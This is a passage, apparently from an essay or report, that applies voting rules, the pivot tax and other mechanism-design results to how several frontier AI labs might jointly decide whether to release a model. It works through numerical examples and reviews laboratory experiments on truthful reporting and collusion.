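The vote sometimes picks the wrong option, but the resulting losses are smaller than the tax. A simple majority vote also has an advantage for a group choosing its own procedure, because in every case at least half the members do at least as well under it as under any other rule in this class. In the running example, these members are B and C.

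The best quota depends on supporters' average gain, G, and opponents' average loss, L. For n members, it is n × L / (G + L), rounded up to a whole number. With three members, if a designer expects supporters to gain 30 billion on average and opponents to lose 11 billion, the formula gives 3 × 11 / 41, or about 0.8 before rounding, so one yes vote is enough. If supporters gain 1 billion and opponents lose 50 billion, it gives about 2.9, so release needs all three votes.

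A quota of one brings back the unilateralist's curse, since any one lab could release the model. But the formula leaves out effects on the public. If release also caused 20 billion of harm outside the group, the designer would add 20 to the numerator, giving 53 / 41, or about 1.3, so release would need two votes.

### If the tax money benefits the public

The comparison changes if the tax goes to the public. If a dollar is worth as much to the public as to a lab, the pivot tax reaches the full 1.22 in the three-member example, about 8% more than the vote. The tax collects 0.56 on average, so it does better than the vote only if the public gets more than 83 cents of benefit from each dollar collected.

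The labs would still prefer the vote, because their own total would be 1.13 under the vote and 0.66 under the tax. A regulator acting for the public might favour the tax instead.

The case for voting also depends on assumptions that fit a committee of equals better than a group of AI developers. The lab that built a model usually has the most to gain from releasing it, so the labs' values don't come from a single distribution. If most releases change little but a few transform a company's prospects, hazard rates could fall as values rise. Drexl and Kleiner show that if hazard rates fall over the whole range of values, the pivot tax is the best rule, even when the tax payments are lost to the group.

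The labs' values may also be correlated. In that case, the pivot tax can beat every quota rule in large groups if the right decision depends on unknown conditions that change how much members care but not how many are expected to object. The proof does not cover a group of three. If the labs vote on private evidence about danger, the assumption of private values also fails.

The designer can also beat the vote by ignoring one member's value, letting the others decide using the pivot tax, and giving the tax revenue to the member left out. With four members and the same spread of values, this yields 1.22 on average, compared with 1.13 for the best vote. With three members it yields only 1.00, because leaving one out removes a third of the information.

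### Linking many decisions

A vote can reveal something about strength of preference if casting it is costly. In *Linear Voting Rules*, Grüner and Tröger (2018) study voluntary voting where each voter bears a small cost. People with little at stake abstain, so the votes cast come from those who care more. If the cost is small and the quota is the best one for compulsory voting, making the vote voluntary increases expected welfare. For frontier labs, the cost might be a safety evaluation required before voting. But a lab with billions of dollars at stake would be unlikely to abstain to save that expense.

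A group that makes many decisions can use influence over later decisions in place of money. Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes in 2005. Each member receives a new vote for every decision and can save it for a later one that matters more.

To see how this could help, suppose each of the three labs has built a model and the pattern of gains and losses rotates.

| Model built by | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C |
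|---|---|---|---|
| A | +30 | −12 | −10 |
| B | −10 | +30 | −12 |
| C | −12 | −10 | +30 |

With separate majority votes, the labs would hold all three models and each would get zero. Suppose instead that each lab has three votes to divide among the three decisions, and that a tie still means hold. If every lab puts all its votes on releasing its own model, the labs release all three, and each gains a net 8 billion dollars without paying anyone. No lab can do better by changing its votes if the others keep theirs the same. To block B's model, A would have to use all three of its votes, which would save it 10 billion but cost it the 30 billion from its own release.

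However, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. If B and C each put one vote on its own model and left the rest unused, A could put one vote on its own model and one against each of theirs. It would gain 30 billion and lose nothing. A lab's best use of its votes depends on what it expects the others to do.

Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that a group can get as close as it likes to the efficient result without payments by linking enough decisions. If a lab is likely to care intensely about one decision in ten, their method lets it report intense feelings about only one in ten, so it has a reason to save those reports for the decisions it cares about most.

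According to Drexl and Kleiner (2014), in *Preference Intensities in Repeated Collective Decision-Making*, this method requires many decisions of identical form, a designer who knows how often each strength of preference occurs, and members who share that knowledge. If the members decide one case at a time, they must also be extremely patient. The paper then looks for rules that work when members are less certain about each other's values. With two members and increasing hazard rates, a simple vote is again the best rule among those that always follow a unanimous preference. If values are also symmetric around zero, a vote is the best of all rules that don't use chance. These results hold however patient the members are, but nobody has extended them to three or more members.

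Linking is most useful for routine choices that come up often, such as which customers should have access to an existing model. But if the labs are deciding whether to release an unusually powerful model and expect no comparable decision later, each will cast all its votes on that decision. With three votes each, A would lose by six to three instead of two to one, and the result would reflect strength of preference no better than an ordinary majority vote.

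A lab that the release would put out of business also has little use for saved votes, so it has no reason to hold any back. If a release caused a catastrophe, influence over later decisions could not compensate those who had opposed the release.

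## When the reports concern a shared risk

A majority vote and the pivot tax are both strategy-proof only if each lab knows what release is worth to it. If the model might cause a catastrophe, that value depends partly on how dangerous the model is, and another lab may hold some of the evidence. Economists call values interdependent when one participant's information changes what an outcome is worth to the others. *Interdependent Public Projects* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an auction for drilling rights, where one bidder's knowledge about whether there is oil matters to all the bidders.

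Commercial information can have the same effect. In the running example, B's $12 billion loss depends on how good A's model is, which A knows more about than B does. Danger is the harder case because it can affect every lab at once, and the lab that knows most about it often has the most to gain from release.

### Hiding a bad test result

In a separate example of the problem, a catastrophe would cost each of the three labs $100 billion. Each lab has tested the model privately, and the true probability of a catastrophe is the average of the three results. Each lab also has a commercial stake, which is what release is worth to it apart from any catastrophe.

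| | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial stake | +30 | −2 | −2 | +26 |
| Test result | 30% | 3% | 3% | 12% (average) |
| Expected loss from a catastrophe | −12 | −12 | −12 | −36 |
| Release value | +18 | −14 | −14 | −10 |

The total is −10 billion, so holding is the right decision. The official asks each lab for its commercial stake and its test result, calculates the probability and applies the pivot tax.

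Suppose A reports a test result of 0%. The computed probability falls to 2%, so the official values release at +28 billion for A and −4 billion each for B and C. The total is +20 billion, so the labs release the model. A pays 8 billion, the combined loss the official expects B and C to suffer. But release is still worth 18 billion to A, so A gains 10 billion from the lie. B and C each lose 14 billion on average.

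The objectors, by contrast, have a reason to overstate the risk. If everyone is honest, the labs hold the model, but without B, A and C would total 18 − 14 = +4 and release it. B is therefore pivotal and pays 4 billion, and so does C. If B reports 9% instead of 3%, the computed probability rises to 14%, the total for A and C falls to zero, and B pays nothing.

### Why the proof no longer applies

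The earlier proof that honesty is a dominant strategy treats S_i, the total value that the other labs place on release, as something lab i cannot change. Here the total for B and C is

S_A = −4 − 200p

where p is the computed probability of a catastrophe, and A's test result is part of p. Each percentage point that A takes off its result lowers p by a third of a point and A's tax by two thirds of a billion dollars. By taking off all 30 points, A cuts its tax from 28 billion to 8 billion, although the expected harm to B and C is still 28 billion.

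The official could calculate A's tax from B's and C's test results alone. The probability would then be 3% and the tax 10 billion, whatever A reported. But A's report would still affect the decision, and A would pay 10 billion for a release worth 18 billion to it.

### A price that works for one private number

A different price does work if everyone already knows the commercial stakes and each lab's only secret is its test result. If B's and C's results are both 3%, release is the right decision when A's result is below 20%. At exactly 20%, the probability is about 8.7%, and release is worth 21.3 billion to A and costs B and C the same amount combined.

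The official can therefore offer release to A at a fixed price of 21.3 billion. Release is worth more than that to A if its result is below 20%, and less if its result is above 20%. With its true result of 30%, A values release at 18 billion, so it prefers to hold and has no reason to hide the result.

Under this rule, honesty is sure to be A's best strategy only if B and C are honest too. The price depends on the results that B and C report, while the value of release to A depends on their true results. Honesty is therefore an ex post equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy. It is best for each participant whatever the others know, provided that they report it truthfully.

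The method also requires that bad news for the group be bad news for A, which may not hold for a capability that is both profitable and dangerous. In the running example, where the release values are +30, −12 and −10, suppose A's tests might reveal a hacking ability that would add 10 billion to A's revenue and cost B and C 20 billion each. The total is +8 without this ability and −22 with it, so the labs should release the model only if the ability is absent. But A would pay up to 30 billion for release without the ability and up to 40 billion with it, so it would accept any price for the dangerous model that it would accept for the safe one.

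*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) shows that when each participant has one private number, efficient decisions require a monotonicity condition of this kind. Cohen and colleagues identify a similar condition for choices among several projects, which compares how a participant's information changes its own value with how it changes the group's total.

### Two private facts and one price

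Usually only a frontier lab itself knows its commercial stake and its test results. When both are private, no price can separate the cases that the official needs to tell apart. In the following two cases, B and C are as before.

| A's commercial stake | A's test result | Probability of catastrophe | Release value to A | Total for all three | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | 30% | 12% | +18 | −10 | hold |
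| +20 | 0% | 2% | +18 | +10 | release |

Release is worth 18 billion to A in both cases, so A wants release in both if the price is lower and hold in both if it is higher. At a price of exactly 18 billion, A is indifferent and willing to follow the official's advice. But the same conflict arises when release is worth 17 billion to A in both cases, or 19 billion in both, and one price cannot equal all of these values.

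The conflict arises because A and the group weigh the two facts differently. One more percentage point in A's test result is as bad for A as losing a third of a billion dollars in revenue, but as bad for the three labs together as losing a billion. Jehiel and Moldovanu proved that efficient decisions are compatible with honest reporting only if these private and social rates of exchange agree. When participants have several pieces of private information, they agree only in exceptional cases, such as when values are private or meet a particular symmetry condition.

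This result is strong because it holds even under a weaker standard of honesty, where honesty only has to be best on average for a lab that expects the others to be honest, and even if the budget doesn't balance. The expected-externality mechanism met that standard and balanced the budget, but it relied on private values.

In 2006, Jehiel, Moldovanu and two co-authors published another theorem about rules under which honesty is an ex post equilibrium. As Cohen and colleagues summarise it, when participants have several pieces of private information and can make payments, the only non-random rules that work in general are constant ones. Under a constant rule, the labs would always release or always hold the model, whatever their tests found.

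The words "in general" allow exceptions, and the averaging formula in this example is one. The official could release the model whenever A's commercial stake, minus a third of a billion for each point in its test result, exceeded a fixed number. B's and C's results would change only what A paid. Nobody could gain by lying, but the decision would not depend on B's and C's evidence, and it would be the same in both cases in the table.

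A designer might settle for decisions that are good but not always the best. Cohen and colleagues studied how close a truthful rule can get to the highest total value in public projects, where each person has one private number and no project harms anyone. They assumed that good news adds less to a person's value when the others already have good news. That assumption is enough for reasonable results in auctions, but in some public-project cases no truthful rule, including any lottery over truthful rules, can guarantee more total value than choosing a project at random.

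One rule could guarantee a quarter of the highest total if the organiser can keep some people from using the project, as with a library or a swimming pool. It excludes some participants at random and uses their information to decide for the rest. An official cannot exclude a lab from a catastrophe, so this rule cannot be used for the risks in the example.

### Payments after the outcome is known

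All these results assume that the labs settle their payments before anyone sees what the release does. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed that efficient decisions become possible if the payments can wait. His mechanism has two stages:

1. Each lab reports its private information, and the official picks the option with the highest total value.
2. After the outcome, each lab reports the gain or loss it actually had, and the official uses these reports to set the payments.

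Each lab receives the others' actual gains or pays for their actual losses. In the example, A would owe 4 billion after a safe release, because B and C would each lose 2 billion. After a catastrophe, A would owe 204 billion, because B and C would each lose 102 billion.

A's false test result can still bring about a release, but it no longer makes the release cheaper. The true probability of a catastrophe is 12%, so A expects to pay

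0.88 × 4 + 0.12 × 204 = 28 billion

Release is worth 18 billion to A before the payment, and the payment leaves A with an expected loss of 10 billion. The group's expected loss is the same, so A now wants the decision that is best for the group and has no reason to hide its result.

The second stage is less secure. B's report of its own loss changes what A pays but not what B pays or receives, so B does equally well whether or not it is honest. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) therefore describes this stage as only weakly truthful. Because B competes with A, it might report a loss of 20 billion instead of 2 billion after a safe release, which would raise A's payment from 4 to 22 billion. If A expected this, it might oppose a release that would benefit all three. A mechanism by Nath and Zoeter (2013) makes honest reporting strictly better for participants in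 the second stage.

Data-driven VCG mechanisms need no second round of reports. The labs report their information once, and the official later combines the reports with data about the outcome, such as whether a catastrophe occurred. In the example, 4 billion of A's bill would come from the commercial stakes that B and C reported before the decision. The other 200 billion would depend on a public event, so B and C could not inflate it afterwards.

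The theorems behind these mechanisms show that the incentives work exactly in two cases. In the first, the data fully reveal the fact that mattered, which here is how dangerous the model was. In the second, each lab's payoff is a linear function of some quantity, and the data give an estimate of that quantity that is right on average.

The example fits the second case. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether the probability of catastrophe was 12% or 2%. But if the official records 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for a safe release, the recorded value averages 0.12 when the probability is 12%. Each lab's expected loss rises in proportion to the probability, so a bill based on this single observation is also right on average. A lab then does best by reporting honestly, even after it learns what the others reported, as long as they were honest.

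If payoffs are not linear, the mechanism works only approximately, though it gets closer to the ideal as more data improves the estimate. That suits advertising, one of the proposed applications, where an auctioneer can observe many clicks. Releasing a new frontier model provides a single observation, and a rare catastrophe would usually not occur even if the labs had badly underestimated its probability.

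Labs may also refuse to join. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives an example in which a two-stage mechanism like Mezzetti's is efficient and truthful but never guarantees that both the buyer and the seller want to take part. Lab A has the same objection to the two-stage mechanism as to the ordinary pivot tax. If all three test results were 3%, A would gain 27 billion by releasing alone, but only 17 billion on average if it joined and paid for the others' losses.

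### When the lab cannot pay

A bill of 204 billion deters A only if A could pay it. Suppose the most that anyone could collect from A after a catastrophe is 50 billion. Its expected payment falls to

0.88 × 4 + 0.12 × 50 = 9.52 billion

Release is worth 18 billion to A, so A again gains by hiding its result, this time by about 8.5 billion. With this limit, A would favour release at any probability below about 18%, but release is good for the group only below about 8.7%. To make A want to hold at 12%, the official would have to be able to collect about 121 billion from A just after it had lost 100 billion in the same catastrophe.

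Even A's own loss of 100 billion may not fully deter it, because shareholders with limited liability cannot lose more than the company is worth. If they could lose at most 40 billion in a catastrophe, including any payment to the other labs, A would favour release at any probability of catastrophe below about 39%.

Including the public makes the shortfall larger. If the catastrophe would also cost the public $1,000 billion, A would need to owe $1,204 billion afterward to take all the harm into account.

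The official could reduce all of A's payments by 154 billion without changing A's incentives, because the differences between the payments would stay the same. A would then pay 50 billion after a catastrophe, receive 150 billion after a safe release, and receive 154 billion for a hold. A would still report honestly, but somebody would have to give it 154 billion for not releasing a dangerous model.

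A could instead deposit the 204 billion before the release and get back whatever it did not owe. But it would have to raise that sum for a release that earns it at most 30 billion, so a lab without large reserves could not release even a fairly safe model. Insurance would be cheaper, but the insurer would need to know the risk. If the insurer believed a false result from A and put the probability at 2%, it might charge about 4 billion for a promise to pay 204 billion, and that promise would cost the insurer 24 billion on average. A would then have a reason to deceive the insurer, the same one it had for deceiving the official.

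After the worst catastrophes, there may be nobody left to collect the money or no working court to order the payment. A would then expect to pay only 0.88 × 4 = 3.52 billion, all of it after safe releases, and would gain about 14.5 billion by hiding its result. Payments made after the outcome are therefore least effective against the most extreme risks.

The official could instead try to charge for warning signs. Suppose a minor incident is known to be five times as likely as a catastrophe, so a model with a 12% chance of catastrophe has a 60% chance of a minor incident. The official could charge A 4 billion after release and another 40 billion if a minor incident occurred. A would again expect to pay 4 + 0.6 × 40 = 28 billion, but it would never owe more than 44 billion, which it could afford.

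This depends on knowing how many minor incidents occur for each catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable figure for a new kind of model. A would also have a strong reason to conceal incidents, or to prevent the visible ones without reducing the underlying danger.

### A hold leaves no evidence

If the labs hold the model, nobody sees what a release would have caused. An official who suspects that A has understated a risk may find out after the release, but if a lab stops the release by overstating a risk, the official has no outcome to compare with its report.

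Suppose A's test result had been 3%, the same as B's and C's. The total would be 26 − 9 = +17 billion, so the labs should release the model. If B falsely reports 60%, the computed probability rises to 22% and the labs hold it. At that probability, A and C together would also lose from release, so B is not pivotal and pays nothing under the ordinary pivot tax.

The official can discourage this by paying B the others' actual gains after a release, as in Mezzetti's mechanism. B would receive 28 billion after a safe release and pay 172 billion after a catastrophe. At the true probability of 3%, B would expect to receive 22 billion. Its expected loss of 5 billion from the release would become a gain of 17 billion, which a false alarm would cost it. But paying all three labs this way would require 34 billion of outside money on average.

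The official could recover some of this by charging B an amount that does not depend on B's report. For example, the official might assume that B's test result is 3% and charge B 22 billion, the value that release would then have for A and C. B would pay this whether or not the labs released the model.

The charge seems fair if B raised a false alarm. But if its result of 60% was genuine, release would have cost A and C a combined 16 billion on average, so B's warning helped them, yet B still pays 22 billion for the hold. Once B has joined, honesty is still its best choice, because a release would leave it even worse off. But B would prefer to stay outside the mechanism and warn the others for free.

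Tests can still provide evidence about a model after the labs decide to hold it. An independent team with access to the model could repeat A's and B's tests to check whether the labs' reports were accurate. Adding testers would also reduce each lab's influence over the estimate. In *A Dynamic Non-direct Implementation Mechanism for Interdependent Value Problems*, McLean and Postlewaite (2015) describe their earlier finding that small changes to a VCG mechanism can restore honest reporting when participants are "informationally small", meaning that each one's information adds little to what the others collectively know.

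A is not informationally small in the example, because hiding its result changes the probability by 10 percentage points. If 27 more teams had tested the model and all 30 results counted equally, the same lie would change the probability by only 1 point. Adding teams helps only if they are as capable as A's own. If they all missed a danger that A had found, averaging in their results would almost entirely hide A's warning.

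Comparing the labs' reports with each other is a cheaper check, but it can backfire. Three tests of the same model should tend to agree, so an official might fine any lab whose result is far from the rest. In the example, A's honest result of 30% is far from the other two and its false result of 0% is close to them, so the fine would punish A for telling the truth.

### Voting on private evidence

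If payments are impossible, the labs could vote. But when votes depend on private evidence, a lab may have good reason to vote against what its own tests suggest, even if all the labs want the same thing.

Condorcet's eighteenth-century argument that groups judge better than individuals assumes that people vote according to their own evidence. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that voting this way is often irrational. A vote matters only when it changes the result, so a voter should ask what the others must have seen for that to happen.

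Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Three labs test it independently, and each test is right 80% of the time. Every lab would gain 10 billion from releasing a safe model and lose 20 billion from releasing a dangerous one, so they all want to release the model if the probability of danger is below one third.

If A's test suggests danger, the probability of danger is 80% given that test alone. But if release requires a unanimous vote, A's vote matters only when B and C both vote yes. If B and C vote according to their tests, both tests must then have suggested that the model was safe. Given one worrying result and two reassuring ones, the probability of danger is 20%, so A should vote yes despite its own test.

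B and C can reason in the same way, but if every lab always voted yes, A could no longer infer anything from the votes. In the equilibrium where all the labs behave alike, each votes yes after a reassuring result and sometimes after a worrying one. A lab with a worrying result votes yes about 11% of the time when there are three labs and about 49% of the time when there are six.

| Rule and behaviour | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of releasing a safe model |
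|---|---|---|
| Three labs, unanimity, each follows its test | 0.8% | 51% |
| Three labs, unanimity, strategic voting | 2.5% | 56% |
| Six labs, unanimity, each follows its test | less than 0.01% | 26% |
| Six labs, unanimity, strategic voting | 4.3% | 52% |
| Three labs, majority, each follows its test | 10.4% | 90% |

Adding three more labs makes a dangerous release more likely when labs vote strategically, although it would make one far less likely if they all followed their tests. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, found the same pattern in juries that must be unanimous to convict. They showed that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise with the size of the jury, and that unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely.

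A majority vote removes the temptation in this example. A's vote then matters only if B and C disagree, in which case their results cancel out and A should follow its own. A majority vote releases dangerous models more often than unanimity does, but it releases far more of the safe ones. Each lab's expected gain is about 3.4 billion under a majority vote and 2.5 billion under unanimity with strategic voting.

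These figures depend on how bad a dangerous release would be. If a dangerous release would cost each lab 19 times what a safe one would earn, the labs would want release only if the probability of danger was below 5%. With three labs, A should then vote no after a worrying result, because the 20% probability is too high. With six labs, one worrying result and five reassuring ones put the probability at about 0.4%, so A would again have a reason to vote yes. This assumes that the tests are independent.

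The unilateralist's curse calls for the opposite correction, because a lab acting alone changes the outcome only if every other lab has declined to release.

People seem to vote strategically in practice. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six under majority and unanimity rules, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large share of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well, but the groups' decisions did not fully match its predictions.

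Labs could also share their test results before voting. In the example, all three labs would then want release if at least two results were reassuring, so unanimity would work as well as a majority vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds limited communication to the jury model and, separately, the possibility of a mistrial. In each case it finds conditions under which jurors vote according to their evidence and unanimity does better than any other voting rule.

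Sharing works well here because the labs have the same interests, but it is less reliable when they don't. In the earlier example with test results of 30%, 3% and 3%, suppose B and C would each gain 2.5 billion from a safe release instead of losing 2 billion. They would vote yes if they thought the probability of a catastrophe was 2%, and no if they knew it was 12%. Under a unanimity rule, A could get the model released by telling them before the vote that its own result was 0% instead of 30%.

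## Laboratory tests of the pivot tax

As long as release values are private, reporting its value honestly is a lab's safest choice under the pivot tax. People may not recognise this, because the tax is harder to understand than a vote. Economists have studied this by paying volunteers, usually students, to use the tax in laboratory experiments. The experimenter assigns each person a value for an imaginary project, and can then check who reported it truthfully and whether the group made the right decision.

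### How many people tell the truth

Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, credits Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) with the first well-controlled test of the tax on a yes-or-no decision. They explained the rule to groups of five or ten people and gave each person a positive or negative value that the others did not know. About one report in ten was truthful, and 13 of the 20 subjects never reported their true value. Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber (2011), in the working-paper version of *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, add that the subjects' reports came no closer to their true values as they gained experience.

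In 2001 Kawagoe and Mori compared this procedure with one in which subjects also received a payoff table showing what each possible report would earn. According to Homma and colleagues, 16% of reports were truthful without the table and 47% with it.

The running example shows why a table helps. Lab B would lose $12 billion from the release, and the other labs affect its payoff only through the total of their reports. An official could give B a table like this, in billions of dollars:

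| Total of the others' reports | B reports −12 (the truth) | B reports −19 | B reports −40 | B reports 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | −12 | −12 | −30 | −12 |
| +20 | −12 | −12 | −20 | −12 |
| +15 | −12 | −15 | −15 | −12 |
| +5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −12 |
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B can see from the table, without having to follow the proof, that a false report never does better than the truthful one. But B can also see that in every row at least one false report does just as well.

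Homma and colleagues gave their subjects payoff tables and did not explain the tax. The subjects worked in pairs and reported whole numbers, so each person had two equally safe reports. Someone whose value was 9, for example, always earned the same by reporting 8 as by reporting 9. Between 74% and 87% of reports were one of the two safe numbers, depending on the person's value and whether they could see their partner's payoffs.

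That is much higher than Kawagoe and Mori's 47%, but the figures are not directly comparable. People whose value was 9 reported exactly 9 only 18% of the time when they could see their partner's payoffs, and 32% of the time when they could not. Having only one partner may also have made the decision easier.

### Lies that cost nothing

Kawagoe and Mori suggested that people have trouble finding the truthful strategy because many false reports earn the same payoff. Cason and three co-authors tested this idea in 2006 by comparing the pivot tax with a Groves mechanism in which every false report lowers the player's payoff. Subjects played in pairs and had payoff tables under both rules. About half of the pairs played the truthful equilibrium under the pivot tax, compared with 81% under the other mechanism.

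Under the second mechanism, each pair chose an amount instead of answering yes or no. For the labs, the amount might be the number of months to delay a release. Suppose each of three labs has a favourite delay and loses the square of the difference between its favourite and the actual delay. The total loss is then smallest at the average of the three favourites. Under a Groves mechanism, each lab does best when the total loss is smallest. A lab that overstates its favourite by three months moves the average by one month, which adds 3 × 1² = 3 to the total loss and leaves that lab worse off by 3.

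Even a small lie changes the length of the delay and so costs something, though a lie of 0.3 months costs only 0.03. When the choice is between release and hold, a small lie usually doesn't change the decision.

Healy tested a version of VCG in which groups also chose an amount, but each person had to report two numbers. He recruited 100 students at the California Institute of Technology and put them in groups of five. Each group used one of five rules for 50 rounds to decide how much of a public good to buy at 100 per unit, and four groups used each rule. The students knew their own values but not anyone else's, and had a calculator that showed what they would earn under any combination of reports they entered.

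Each person valued y units of the good at by − ay², and under VCG reported both a and b. Reporting two numbers again made it possible to lie without earning less. For example, one student in each group had a = 1 and b = 34. If everyone reported honestly, the group would buy about 4.81 units. If this student instead reported a = 2 and b = 43.6, the group would still buy about 4.81 units and the student would earn the same.

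Half of all decisions under VCG were truthful, and the rest clustered around false reports that paid just as well. Healy explained this with a simple learning model in which people expect the others to do roughly what they have done recently, and choose a report that would be best in that case. He compared versions that averaged over anywhere from one to ten recent rounds, and chose five rounds as the best fit.

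A person who relies on a single prediction sees many reports as equally good, and choosing any of them does no harm as long as the prediction is roughly right. People therefore repeat false reports that have cost them nothing.

In the running example, B could report −19 every time without paying a tax, as long as A and C together reported +20. If A's next model were worth only $28 billion to it, the total would be 28 − 19 − 10 = −1, so the labs would hold. B would then pay a tax of $18 billion to avoid a loss of $12 billion. A student who made this mistake in one of 50 rounds might learn from it, but frontier labs would make far fewer joint decisions.

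### How VCG compared with other rules

Healy's other four rules do not make honesty a dominant strategy for everyone. Under voluntary contribution, each person pays for as many units as they like. The proportional tax also lets people add units, but divides the total cost equally. The Groves–Ledyard and Walker rules add payments to the proportional tax so that the group buys the right amount and loses no money if it reaches a Nash equilibrium.

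| Rule | Units bought in equilibrium (the best amount is 4.81) | What the subjects did |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contribution | 1 | Came close to equilibrium |
| Proportional tax | 6 | Did not settle |
| Groves–Ledyard | 4.81 | Came close to equilibrium |
| Walker | 4.81 | Did not settle, and often ended up with less than they started with |
| VCG | 4.81 if everyone is honest | Told the truth half the time, and otherwise mostly told costless lies |

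VCG was the most efficient of the five mechanisms. The Walker rule is better in theory because it balances the budget, but it depends on people finding the equilibrium, and they can move further away from it when they react to each other's recent choices. Under VCG, people can report honestly without reacting to what others do.

VCG did well partly because of the values Healy chose, under which honest reporting would give the group more than 99% of the possible benefit even after the tax. In the running example, the labs would lose 22 billion in tax on a release worth 8 billion to them. Healy's result therefore suggests that people can use VCG well enough to reach good decisions, but not that the tax would be small for three labs.

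### When a wrong report leads to a wrong decision

Homma and colleagues tested the yes-or-no version of the tax with the two-person project described earlier, which costs 20 and is worth 9 to one person and 13 to the other. The project should go ahead because it has a net benefit of 2.

The researchers compared the tax with a version of voluntary contribution in which each person offers between 0 and 20. If the offers add up to at least 20, the project goes ahead and both people pay what they offered. Otherwise they pay nothing. They expected most pairs to offer 8 and 12, which leaves each person 1 better off.

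Homma and colleagues reported the full experiment in a 2017 version of the paper. It had 160 students in four separate treatments, and each student played 20 rounds with changing partners. In two treatments the payoff tables showed both players' payoffs, and in the other two they showed only the student's own.

| Rule | Payoffs shown | Pairs that chose as predicted | Project went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
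| Voluntary contribution | both people's | 78% | 79% |
| Pivot tax | both people's | 61% | over 92% |
| Voluntary contribution | own only | 23% | 26% |
| Pivot tax | own only | 74% | over 92% |

The predicted choices under the pivot tax are the safe reports. When subjects could see both people's payoffs, 39% of pairs included at least one unsafe report, but fewer than 8% of pairs failed to build the project. Most of the unsafe reports therefore did not change the decision.

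The tax also has equilibria that lead to the wrong decision. Here, a pair would reach one if both people understated their values by at least 2. There were 96 such combinations of reports, but no pair chose any of them in either treatment.

The tax's advantage over voluntary contribution is clear only when people do not know each other's payoffs, where the difference was statistically significant in all 20 rounds. When people could see both payoffs, the evidence is mixed. In a 2018 version of their paper, Homma and colleagues pooled the rounds and found that the tax led to significantly better decisions. In the 2017 version, a round-by-round comparison showed no significant difference in 19 of the 20 rounds. The 2022 journal article by Homma and colleagues also reports no significant difference.

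AI labs are closer to the case in which people see only their own payoffs, since the tax is used because nobody else knows their stakes. But the effect of seeing others' payoffs may depend on the experiment's design. Homma and colleagues report that in a 1999 experiment by Marks and Croson, voluntary contribution led to the right decision 48% of the time when people knew each other's values and 54% when they did not. The groups in that experiment had five members, who received an explanation of the rule instead of payoff tables.

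### Good decisions with little to show for them

The tax did worse once payments were counted. Even when both people are honest, the person with the value of 9 pays 10 and ends up 1 worse off than without the project. The other ends up 2 better off after tax, so together they gain only 1 of the possible 2.

If the first person reports 8 instead of 9, their own payoff doesn't change, but the other's tax rises from 1 to 2 and the pair gains nothing in total. When subjects saw only their own payoffs, 295 of the 400 pairs made safe reports, and in 182 of those the first person reported 8. Those 182 pairs made the right decision but were no better off in total than if they had rejected the project.

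Homma and colleagues found that when subjects could see both people's payoffs, voluntary contribution left pairs with a significantly larger total gain than the pivot tax did. It was also much better at ensuring that nobody lost by taking part. When subjects saw only their own payoffs, the total gains did not differ significantly. Voluntary contribution often failed to produce the project, but people then kept their money.

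Some subjects may have tried to spare their partners the tax. When subjects with a value of 9 could see their partner's payoffs, 70 of their 400 reports were 10, which reduced the partner's tax to zero. Reports of 10 were rare when they could not see those payoffs.

The effect of mistakes also depends on how close the decision is. In the running example, the true total is +8 billion, so the labs still make the right decision if each report is off by 2 billion. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 billion for each lab, the reported total has the wrong sign about 6% of the time. This rises to about 32% with a standard deviation of 10 billion.

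Mistakes that do not change the decision can still raise someone else's tax. If B and C each overstate their loss by 3 billion, the total is still positive, at +2 billion, so the release goes ahead, but A's tax rises from 22 to 28 billion.

### What happens when people can talk

Gantner and colleagues tested whether groups could defeat the tax by coordinating their lies. They ran the experiment at the University of Innsbruck with 80 subjects in groups of five. In each group, a majority of three shared one set of values and a minority of two shared another. Everyone knew all the values, which should have made collusion easier. Each group decided on four projects separately and could accept any number of them.

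| Project | Value to each majority member | Value to each minority member | Group total | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | +30 | +10 | +110 | accept |
| Beta | −20 | +40 | +20 | accept |
| Gamma | −30 | −20 | −130 | reject |
| Delta | +10 | −40 | −50 | reject |

Reports could range from −60 to +60 in steps of 10. The three majority members could always block Beta by all reporting −60, and could always get Delta by all reporting +60. In either case, none of them would pay tax, whatever the minority reported.

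If the majority colluded, the group would accept Alpha and Delta instead of Alpha and Beta. Before taxes, each majority member would earn 40 points instead of 10, while each minority member would lose 30 points instead of earning 50. The group's total would fall from 130 to 60.

Half of the groups could not communicate. In the other half, members could chat by computer for five minutes, but only with people on their own side. Their agreements were not binding. Every group played ten rounds. Subjects had payoff tables and, after each round, saw the total of the reports but not who had reported what.

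Without chat, the majority rarely colluded. Only 9% of its reports on Beta and 10% on Delta were at the extreme that guaranteed its preferred result. Groups accepted the colluding majority's preferred pair of projects 27.5% of the time. They accepted the efficient pair 35% of the time overall and 54% in the last three rounds.

Depending on the project, only 9% to 21% of the majority's reports and 10% to 14% of the minority's in these groups were exactly truthful. Including the other equally safe report raises the majority's figure to between one third and one half. In 14% of cases, majority members paid a tax to get Delta accepted. The tax averaged 20 points, although the project was worth only 10 to them, which suggests that some did not understand the rule.

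At first sight, the minority did better than it should have. About 43% of its reports on Beta were at the maximum, and in almost 20% of cases a minority member paid a tax to get Beta accepted. The tax averaged 28.7 points for a project worth 40, so these members still gained on average. The majority could have stopped them at no cost by coordinating, but did not.

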